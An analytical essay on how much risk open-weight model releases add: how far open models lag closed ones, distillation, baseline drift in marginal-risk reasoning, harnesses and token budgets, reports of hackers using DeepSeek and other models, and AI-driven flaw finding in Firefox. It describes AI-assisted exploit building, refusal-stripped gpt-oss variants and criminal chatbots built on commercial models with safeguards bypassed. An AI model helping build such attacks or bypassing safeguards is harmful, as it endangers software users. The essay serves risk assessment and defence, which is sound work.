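AISI states that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open models will reproduce the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its comparisons covered closed models only up to February 2026, and an average from a period of steady progress may not apply to an unusually large gain.

Suppose a closed model arrives seven months ahead of the trend, which is roughly where Epoch placed Mythos Preview, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. If open models kept following the old trend five months behind, they would need twelve months to match it. Their measured lag would start at about five months and climb slowly towards twelve, so a study done in the second month could report a short lag even though open models would need another ten months to catch up.

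GLM-5.3 is an early test of this calculation, and the results are mixed. On ExploitBench, it was about level with Mythos Preview after four months, much sooner than the calculation suggests. But ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw in a single piece of software. On Epoch's broader index, GLM-5.3 is still six to seven months behind, and it succeeded in three of 13 simulated operations from Irregular, far short of the best closed models. An open model has therefore matched one important part of the jump, building browser attacks, but the evidence that it has matched the whole jump is much weaker.

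Open models can also improve suddenly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better than GLM-5.2 at coding and agent tasks solely by fine-tuning the older model. Within two months, the number of tasks solved on Anthropic's private 100-task test rose from zero to four. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than a full training run, so defenders can't assume that open developers will need a new generation of models to catch up.

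Cloutier and colleagues expect open developers to keep closing each gap, because "nothing stays secret forever". In their account, a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, and the others work out how it was done and copy it. This is a plausible account of the past, but it covers only advances that others have already copied. A method that depended on far more computing power, or on data only one company had, might take much longer to reproduce.

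Finally, the lag depends on whether any developer that can match the frontier chooses to publish its weights. Alibaba, for example, kept Qwen4-Max closed. If the few companies near the frontier all withheld models with strong hacking or biology abilities, the lag in those abilities would grow even though none of the companies had fallen behind. A single company could then end that lag in a day by publishing its weights.

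## Whether one release brings on the next

The worked estimate depends on when a substitute would have appeared without the release. Nobody can observe that date, only the date when the next comparable model actually came out. If the release shortened the wait for that model from twelve months to six, an estimate based on the actual date would miss half the added harm where targets can't be repaired, and a smaller share where most of them can.

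### How a release can speed up other models

Other developers can build directly on published weights. After DeepSeek trained its open-weight reasoning model R1, it used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose weights were already public. Training a model on a large number of answers from a stronger one is called *distillation*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored only 33.8%. On a set of mathematics problems, even the smallest scored 83.9%, compared with 97.3% for R1.

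A narrow skill therefore seems to pass into a small model more easily than broad knowledge does. That could matter for misuse, since an attacker often wants only one skill. However, these results don't show whether hacking transfers as well as mathematics. The distilled models could not have existed without R1, so they don't count as substitutes that would have arrived anyway.

In the strict sense, distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than the finished text. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute these probabilities, and the developer cannot cut off their access the way a company with a closed model can ban a customer. An open model is therefore a more convenient teacher than an equally capable closed one.

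Some derivatives make misuse easier without adding new skills. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed appeared after its release. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can remove safeguards and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves.

Published methods can help rivals too. DeepSeek has described several of its own, including GRPO, a way of training models by trial and error. But rivals can copy an advance without weights or a full description. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months, working from little more than a public outline of its design. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, even though OpenAI kept its weights private.

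A release can also pressure competitors to publish their own models. Epoch AI notes that Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a reason. DeepSeek's R1 may have influenced Baidu's decision to open the model more than how quickly Baidu could build it.

Closed developers face this pressure too. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations and found that at least six considered competitors' models when setting their own safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework allowed it to guard a model's weights less strictly if public models with weaker security had similar capabilities, so an open release could make a closed model easier to steal.

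### What rivals can do without it

Most open developers have far less computing power than the frontier companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers three ways open developers might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the frontier companies' methods, and training on the outputs of those companies' models.

The paper argues that invention is unlikely to favour poorer companies, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power and the richest companies can usually pay more for talent. Richer and poorer companies can copy each other, and even a company that understood a rival's advance immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

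Distillation from closed models looks more useful. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens (words or pieces of words). Epoch treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. It roughly estimates that distillation reduces the computing power needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. It also expects that developers will still need large-scale training by trial and error to produce good reasoning models, even with distillation.

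Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what the R1 distillation used. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has similarly complained of someone prompting Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works. Both companies have a commercial interest in stopping the practice. But if the accusations are true, much of the help that open developers receive comes from closed models, and withholding one open release would not remove it.

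Computing would also keep getting cheaper without any particular release. But at the rates Pilz and colleagues found for image classifiers, better chips alone would take more than six years to cut training costs tenfold. Most of the fall in costs comes from better methods, which spread faster when researchers publish them, so how fast costs fall depends partly on what other developers share.

Each leading open release may do more to help the next if closed companies restrict their strongest models. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was about level with it on ExploitBench four months later. Z.ai therefore probably did not need large numbers of Mythos's answers, though it could have trained on answers from other closed models. If more frontier models stay private, the best model whose answers everyone can train on may be an open one.

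### Four developers behind the leading open models

From May 2025 to April 2026, at least six releases each set a new record for open-weight models on Epoch AI's general index. They came from four companies, all Chinese. The last column gives an upper limit on how long another company took to publish an open model that scored at least as high.

| Model | Developer | Release date | Score | Matched within |
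|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 58 days |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 129 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 57 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 70 days |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 13 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | — |

Epoch leaves GLM-5.1's access type blank, and the scores are uncertain by several points, so the exact order is doubtful. Still, four of the five matches came within three months. If a full training run takes about that long, the companies that caught up had probably started training before the model they matched was public. That is fairly good evidence that these releases did not cause their immediate successors. It doesn't rule out help from earlier releases, or late fine-tuning on a rival's outputs, which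 can take much less time than a full run.

Anyone who said "someone else will do it" was therefore making a prediction about three other companies. Without Moonshot, an equal to DeepSeek-V3.2 would have arrived only 15 days later, because Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 146.6 in February. Without Alibaba, an equal to the updated R1 could have arrived up to 104 days later. These estimates assume that the remaining companies would still have published the same models on the same dates, which is the point in question. They also remove only one company at a time, whereas a single rule from the Chinese government could have stopped all four.

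Companies just behind the leaders can also supply a substitute, a little later. Interconnects describes the open-model frontier of 2025 as "brutally competitive", and Nvidia, Reflection, Meta and Mistral all published models in the autumn of 2026. For a specialised ability such as hacking, however, there may be fewer possible suppliers than you would expect from a general index.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post about frontier developers, argues that when there are only three to ten of them, each must account for a substantial share of the total risk. A commenter gave a counterexample. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a catastrophically powerful system, and the first to succeed has a 90% chance of causing disaster. With two developers the total risk is 86.4%, and a third raises it only to 89.3%. The post's author accepted that dividing the total risk among developers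 can overstate each one's share, but noted that it is more accurate when the risks are small. The example also assumes that developers decide independently, so it leaves out agreements to hold back and pressure to go ahead.

### How small increases add up

A release also changes what later developers compare their models with. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the next developer could cite gpt-oss as well. If each developer accepts a small increase in risk over what is already available, the total risk can grow a lot without any developer breaking its own rule. This is *baseline drift*, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls "risk creep".

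Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse is expected to kill 100 people a year, and that each of ten successive releases raises expected deaths by 5%. Expected deaths are 105 a year after the first release, 110.25 after the second and about 163 after the tenth (100 × 1.05¹⁰). The total increase is 63% rather than 50% because each 5% applies to a larger number. The first release adds 5 deaths a year and the tenth adds 7.8, although both developers would report a 5% increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

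A fixed baseline would expose the drift. If no release could take the risk more than 20% above the original level, the first three would pass and the fourth would not. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which is the riskiest models already available. It finds that AI companies don't consistently say which they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers must not judge an open release by its added risk over their previous one. *Marginal risk is BS* adds that a developer can always satisfy a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. Under a 5% limit, a single release that raised risk by 63% would fail, but the same increase would pass if it were spread over ten releases that each raised risk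 by 5% over the one before.

Even when two models are equally capable, the later one may add danger. Williams and colleagues explain that a rival's model makes another release harmless only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both. They doubt that these conditions usually hold. One model might be better at finding flaws and another at turning them into attacks.

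The strongest argument for a moving baseline is that one developer's refusal to release a model does not stop the sequence unless others also refrain. If the fifth developer in the example keeps its model private and the other nine publish, the total increase is 55% instead of 63%. If the sixth developer's model also adds what the fifth's would have, the total still reaches 63%, but later. Google DeepMind similarly says in its framework that its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer whose rivals are less careful.

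This argument is good if a developer's rivals would ignore its decision, but weaker if the developers are watching one another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the models they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. Four developers could each release a model because they expected the other three to, and all their forecasts would come true. One developer's refusal might then prevent other releases as well as its own, although it could not count on that. An agreement or a law that binds all of them would be more reliable, and having few developers should make either easier to arrange.

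### Evidence that would identify the effect

The clearest test would come if a leading open developer suddenly stopped releasing models for a reason unrelated to its rivals, such as a court order. Researchers could then see whether substitutes arrived more slowly, especially from companies that had built on the developer's weights. A slowdown only at those companies would suggest that the earlier releases had been helping them. If every other company kept its previous pace, the releases probably had little effect on them.

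Meta's retreat from open models is the nearest real case, but it is a poor test of whether one release brings on the next. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, and by April 2026 Meta seemed to be moving away from them, while Chinese open models kept improving. However, Meta had already fallen behind, so rivals had little left to learn from its weights. In October 2025, Epoch AI scored Llama 4 Maverick at 133.5, below DeepSeek's March 2025 model at 136.2. Meta's return to open releases in October 2026 makes the comparison harder still.

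*How far behind are open models?*, the informal comparison of 17 benchmarks, also found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. If R1 had mainly helped other open developers, the gap should have kept narrowing for some months. But closed companies could study R1 too, so the release may have sped up both groups without bringing them closer together.

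Researchers can also look for traces of one model in another by comparing the words and phrases each uses unusually often. One such comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence. Developers could provide much better evidence by disclosing when each training run began and which other models' weights or outputs they used. A rival's release cannot have influenced a run that had already finished, though it may have influenced the decision to release the resulting model.

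## Whether a released model becomes more or less useful to attackers

What people can do with a released model changes over time, even though the published weights stay the same. The worked estimate mostly kept a model's usefulness to attackers constant after release, but in practice further training, better software around the model and bigger computing budgets can all increase it. The effect of age is less obvious, because people switch to newer models quite quickly but the old ones remain as capable as before.

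### Training and tools added later

Developers build a language model in two main stages. The first, more expensive stage produces a *base model*, which has learned to predict text by training on a huge collection of it. *Post-training* then teaches the model to follow instructions and do particular jobs. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through post-training alone. Z.ai said that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than it expected. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* (2026), GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of building attacks.

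The base model under GLM-5.2 could therefore support far more hacking ability than GLM-5.2 had when it came out in June. Z.ai has skilled staff and a lot of computing power, which most criminals lack, so its success doesn't show how much an attacker could have gained from the same base model. But one capable group could publish an improved version for everyone else.

A model can also improve without any change to its weights. By itself a language model only produces text, so to act on a computer it needs a *harness*, a program that passes the model's output to other tools and feeds the results back. In Interconnects, Lambert lists the harness as one of three things needed to build and deploy a model like Mythos, along with the weights and the computing power to run them. Publishing the weights supplies only one of the three, and other people can keep improving harnesses for years.

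Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, tested how well AI systems could spot a common website flaw that lets one user open another user's records (*We have Mythos at Home*, 2026). It gave each system an F1 score, which rewards finding many of the flaws and penalises false alarms. Given only a prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 32%. Semgrep's own system, which runs in a purpose-built harness, scored 53% to 61%. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that the software firm Graphistry found a similar pattern on 59 security challenges. GLM-5.2 solved 28, as did some setups that used closed models, and Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness.

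Both companies have an interest in showing that their harnesses work, and neither result measures what those harnesses would add to GLM-5.2. Still, Semgrep's harness scored at least 14 points above GLM-5.2, twice the difference between GLM-5.2 and Claude Code. An attacker with an open model and a good harness could probably do better than one with a slightly stronger closed model and a poor harness. Better harnesses let an old set of weights do more than it could when it was released, but the gap between open and closed models won't necessarily shrink, since people who use closed models can adopt better harnesses too.

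Extra reference material can also make a model more useful to attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers experimenting with a collection based on more than 85,000 real software flaws that a Chinese platform gathered between 2010 and 2016. A model given such cases may recognise mistakes in code that it would otherwise overlook.

### Bigger computing budgets

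Limiting the number of tokens a model can use roughly limits how long it can work. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured how much this limit matters for hacking in a study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million.

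Lyptus found that time horizons for hacking had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours would take about ten months (log₂(10.5/3.1) ≈ 1.76 doublings). The 5.7-month lag that Lyptus found for open models is one doubling. If extra tokens helped an open model as much as they helped GPT-5.3 Codex, an attacker who used five times as many tokens could more than make up for the lag.

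That is a big assumption, because GPT-5.3 Codex is closed and a weaker model may make poorer use of extra time. According to agentlab-fun, Lyptus also gave the larger budget only to tasks the model had already failed, so some of the improvement could come just from trying again. And the tasks were self-contained exercises with answers a computer could check, unlike most real intrusions.

Sean Heelan, a security researcher, describes a similar effect in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026). He gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked them to build working attacks that exploited it in six scenarios. They built more than 40, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario. A run of 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30, and GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest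 task cost about $50 and took just over three hours. As Heelan made the tasks harder, he could still get solutions by paying for more tokens, until he reached the limit of his budget. The equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times more complex than QuickJS, so attacks on a browser could cost much more.

Heelan explains that money helps most when an agent can search through many possible solutions on its own and quickly check whether one works. An attacker can do this on their own computer with a copy of the target program. But when they move through a company's network, one wrong step may alert the defenders and end the intrusion. More tokens don't always help, even without active defenders. On AISI's simulated network, which had none, GLM-5.2 stalled partway even though it could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

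Open models make large token budgets more affordable. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on its network would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Real costs may differ because AISI ran the open models through other providers.

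An attacker could therefore buy about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. If each run had a hypothetical 5% chance of success and the runs were independent, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷¹). But if the model lacked a skill that the attack required, all 71 would fail.

### The cost of running the weights privately

Those prices are for models that a company hosts. An attacker who uses a host gives up some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive, because the host can see the requests. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that fear of being watched had limited attackers' use of closed AI agents. He thinks GLM-5.2 removes that fear because it can run privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Lambert roughly estimates that a model the size of Mythos would need a hundred H100 chips at $10,000 a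 day, or about $100 per chip. At that rate, GLM-5.2's eight chips would cost around $800 a day, and probably somewhat more because the H200 is newer, which a criminal group could afford more easily than a teenager could.

Epoch AI's finding that frontier performance reaches consumer graphics cards within a year seems to point the other way. A single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of Epoch's text on Longterm Wiki. Epoch cautions that the lag may be somewhat longer on real work, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

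Both can be right because they concern different models. The one on the gaming card is newer and smaller than the old frontier model. Apart from what compression saves, a large model's weights need about as much memory as they did on release day, so running it gets cheaper mainly as chips get cheaper. If calculations per dollar keep doubling every two years, the rate Pilz and colleagues found, Lambert's $10,000 a day would fall to $5,000 after two years and $2,500 after four. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

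A criminal with one graphics card may never run the largest released models, but may get similar abilities from a small model a year later. The large release matters to that person mainly if it helped someone build the small one, for example through distillation.

### How quickly users move on

Most people who try a model soon stop using it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) includes data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Among accounts that tried an open model, 4.8% were still using the same one in the twelfth week, compared with 5.4% for closed models. Many of those who left were probably just trying the model out, and some may have stopped using OpenRouter, so the figures don't show how many moved to a better model. Even 4.8% is a lot of use, because the study counted 11.5 million first uses of open models, and about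 550,000 of those led to continued use in the twelfth week.

In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Lambert calls model weights "very transient on average" and compares them to specific versions of software. Some models last much longer. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly accessible computers that run models with a program called Ollama. Over 362 days, it recorded 26,087 distinct model names on these machines. Half of the names appeared on 18 days or fewer, while Llama 3 and Mistral appeared on 360. By January 2026, about 6,400 machines a day listed SmolLM2 135M, a model that takes up only 271 megabytes.

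A listed model is installed on the machine but may not be in use. Some owners seem to set up a popular model and then change little, which would also explain why the study kept finding an old version of Ollama long after newer ones came out. Businesses may instead keep old models because they have built products around them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open models, found customers using old and new versions of the same models side by side. It covers too short a period to show how fast new versions replace old ones.

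When a closed model is retired, everyone loses access on the same day, whereas Llama 3 has no such date. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that a third of the 172 papers that cited the model appeared after its retirement. Retirement makes experiments hard to repeat, but it also stops criminals from misusing the model.

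Usage is also a poor measure of danger. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) defines a model's lifespan as the time its usage stays above half its peak. This works well for comparing how long scientists keep using models of different popularity. But if a model fell from a peak of a million users to 100,000, its lifespan would be over by this definition, even though the remaining users could include every criminal who ever relied on it.

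### Which models attackers use

Reports from security companies suggest that attackers often prefer a cheap, permissive model to the strongest one. In August 2026 the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 said that hackers linked to the Chinese government favoured DeepSeek's models, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more powerful. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the hackers liked DeepSeek's weak safeguards, low running costs and the ease of customising it. One group used it to write attack code, and another used it to help map a company's internet domains. TeamT5 says these groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using AI, although this doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused.

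TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3, and believed the model was too expensive for hackers to run. That fits Lambert's argument about cost, but it is weak evidence because Moonshot had not planned to publish the weights until the end of July, and TeamT5 can't always tell which model an attacker used.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a clearer case when a hacker's AI agent accidentally exposed his files. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes how the agent, which relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, searched for exposed servers, downloaded published attack code and tried it without further instructions. The model saved the hacker time in choosing targets, but all of the agent's attacks failed. He also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those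 attacks are known to have succeeded.

The same hacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* quotes Andy Piazza of Unit 42, who thinks the hacker's brief trials of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were part of a search for the tools he liked best. Someone who can switch models this easily has little reason to keep using an old one once a better one costs no more. This supports the idea that substitutes quickly make any one release less important, at least for hackers with his skills.

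Attackers also use closed models despite the monitoring. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that hackers linked to China and North Korea had used Google's Gemini to look for software flaws. One North Korean group sent it thousands of repetitive prompts. Other attackers used middlemen and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to paid models. Surveillance clearly doesn't discourage all attackers, though Saxe may be right that it discourages some. Google also found a criminal gang with an attack on a previously unknown flaw, and concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped to develop the attack. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini and has not identified it.

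Some malicious programs send requests to an AI model while they run. PromptSpy, which infects Android phones, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small closed model, to work out where to tap on the screen. Google says it has disabled the assets associated with this activity. In June 2025, Google found the Russian state hackers known as APT28 using PromptSteal, also called LameHug, which sends its requests to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for others to use. Hugging Face can refuse these requests, so attackers can lose access even to an open model unless they run it on their own machine. Reports that hackers used DeepSeek may likewise refer to its online service rather than a private copy.

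Names on criminal markets are even less reliable. Criminals have sold chatbots for hackers since WormGPT appeared in 2023, and buyers may not know which model they are paying for. Xanthorox's seller claims it is an independent model, but Google found that it depends on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. Counts of these services by name are therefore weak evidence of which open models criminals use.

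None of the models these companies identified is as old as the original LLaMA. This suggests that attackers, like other users, abandon text models that fall far behind, although old image generators remain in criminal use. But investigators can easily miss a model that runs on a private machine.

### Abandoned models that could still do harm

When a fraudster moves from an old model to a better one, victims may be worse off because the fraudster has a stronger tool. The old model also remains as a fallback. If governments stopped new open releases, or new models became too expensive or too hard to misuse, attackers could return to the best copies they already had.

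In the worked estimate, an attacker's switch to a better open model counts as the arrival of a substitute. Treating it as a fall in the old model's usefulness as well would count the same change twice. Commey similarly separates the lag between models at release from the time a particular attacker takes to switch and from the attacks that follow.

A released model's usefulness is more likely to rise than fall in the first months, as people improve the harnesses and learn to get more from the weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model steadily becomes more useful after release and is 50% more useful by the time a substitute arrives in the sixth month. If defenders can't repair any targets, the release adds 7.5 months of full-exposure harm, instead of the 6 it would add if its usefulness stayed constant. If they can repair most targets at the speed assumed earlier, it adds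 4.2 months instead of 3.5. The increase is proportionally smaller in the second case because fewer targets remain when the model is most useful. Better harnesses and larger budgets would also work with the substitute, so they raise the total danger to the public for longer than they raise the part due to one release.

Researchers could find out whether an old model is still dangerous to software by giving it current tools and a large budget, then testing it against software as people run it, including on machines nobody has updated.

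## Software: how fast flaws are found, fixed and updated

A flaw in a program is no longer dangerous once somebody discovers it, programmers repair it, the maker distributes the repaired version, and users install it. A released model stops helping an attacker exploit the flaw on a particular computer only when that computer runs the repaired version. During the patch gap, when a fix is visible but not yet installed, the model can become more useful to the attacker.

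Mozilla's Firefox browser is the best-documented example. Its source code is public, and in 2026 Mozilla and outside researchers published detailed results on how well AI models find and exploit its flaws. Firefox also updates itself in the background, so fixes probably reach users of most other software more slowly.

### Discovery

Early in 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. The model reported a serious flaw after twenty minutes. While Anthropic's staff checked the flaw and reported it to Mozilla, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Over two weeks the search widened to nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* lists 22 security flaws among the findings, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs. Those 14 equal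 almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025.

Mozilla then built its own search system, described in its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. An AI agent receives one file, looks for a flaw in it, writes a test that should trigger the flaw, and runs the test. If nothing breaks, the agent keeps looking. The test matters because earlier AI-written bug reports took almost no effort to produce and looked plausible, but programmers needed a long time to show that they were wrong. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), Mozilla's Brian Grinstead says the new system had produced fewer than 15 false alarms.

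Mozilla first ran the system with Opus 4.6 and later with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, meaning an ordinary action such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Two of the flaws Mozilla has described from this work were 15 and 20 years old.

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total in April. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and Mozilla's staff found another 111, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other AI models and older methods such as fuzzing. AI models therefore account for about four in five of the total. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the number of fixes over the previous 14 months at roughly 420. The 2025 average was 21.5 a month, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423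 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

The increase from 22 to 271 overstates the difference between the two models. Anthropic's staff ran the first search for two weeks, while Mozilla had spent months improving its system before the second. Mozilla credits the better methods and the better models equally.

An attacker also has to turn a flaw into an *exploit*, a working attack that uses it. Firefox runs each website in a *sandbox*, a closed-off process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out. Mozilla doesn't try to build exploits for the flaws it finds. It assumes that enough effort could turn any high-severity flaw into part of an attack, so it fixes them all. That is sensible for a browser maker, but it means nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws an attacker could have used.

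In the first search, flaws were much easier to find than to exploit. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn the reported flaws into exploits with Opus 4.6. Only two attempts succeeded, and the resulting exploits worked only in a test environment without the sandbox. Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage for the time being but warned that it was unlikely to last.

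### Whether the supply of flaws can run out

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that Firefox contains a limited number of flaws and that Mozilla can find them all. If so, released models will eventually have nothing left to attack in Firefox. The paper says attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could spend months of expert work finding one that automated tools had missed. A model that can find whatever an expert can removes this advantage, because the defender can use it to search the whole program cheaply. Mozilla has seen no kind of flaw that people can find but the AI model Mythos Preview can't.

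Mozilla has also seen the model find only flaws that an elite researcher could have found. It therefore doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds of flaw. Mozilla designed Firefox in separate parts so that people could understand it, and thinks this limits how strange its flaws can be.

The post concludes that "the defects are finite", but a finite number can still be very large. Mozilla acknowledged in a later account that it had not found them all. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 more flaws, 108 of them high-severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. This count can't be compared with earlier ones because Mozilla now lists separately many flaws that it used to group under one entry. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) adds that counts of published entries are a poor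 measure of security, since companies don't have to list the flaws they find themselves.

*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives a steadier comparison. Since February, Mozilla has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same part of 2025. If few flaws were left, we would expect a lower rate of fixing after eight months. However, Mozilla was also searching harder and with better models, so the rate doesn't show how many remain.

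New code also brings new flaws. Mozilla plans to have its system check every change as programmers submit it, which should catch many flaws early. In a footnote, Mozilla concedes that as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and flaws could then appear faster than anyone finds them.

To make an old model useless against Firefox, though, defenders need to find only the flaws that the model could find, not every flaw. On the evidence so far, Mozilla has not done this for GLM-5.3. In October, eight months into Mozilla's search, the model attacked the latest versions of Firefox partly through an unpublished flaw. Kumari describes a session in which Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combine them into an exploit.

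Mozilla could measure how close it is to finding every flaw a released model can find by running the model on the current version of Firefox and comparing the results with its list of known flaws. If the model found 20 flaws and Mozilla already knew of 18, about a tenth of the flaws the model can find would still be open to the model's other users. Repeating this test over time would give much better evidence than counting fixes, because the number of fixes rises with effort as well as with the number of flaws.

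### Repair

AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check and release each fix. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's bug-fixing effort in the spring. Mozilla's Bobby Holley reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* (Jacobs) that executives at some large technology companies expect to move thousands of engineers to this kind of work for months.

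Large companies seem able to keep up so far. Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) found that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle were fixing close to record numbers of flaws that month, releasing fixes faster, or both. Smaller projects are in a worse position. Volunteers or very small teams maintain much of the free software the internet depends on, and Holley warns that many of them have neither access to the best models nor time to deal with the flaws those models would find. Because their code is public, an attacker can search it for flaws with an open-weight model.

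A maker can also change a program's design so that a whole group of flaws becomes harmless. Some years ago, outside researchers found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox that relied on the same weakness. Mozilla changed the design instead of fixing them one at a time. When Mozilla later read the logs of its AI search for flaws, it saw that the models had repeatedly tried to escape this way and failed.

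The same approach could remove many of the flaws that models find today. Of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, 97 came from one kind of mistake, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. Programming languages such as Rust prevent most mistakes of this kind. But Mozilla says it can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of older code, and Rust protects against only some kinds of flaw. Redesign is therefore slow, but its protection lasts and covers flaws that nobody has found yet.

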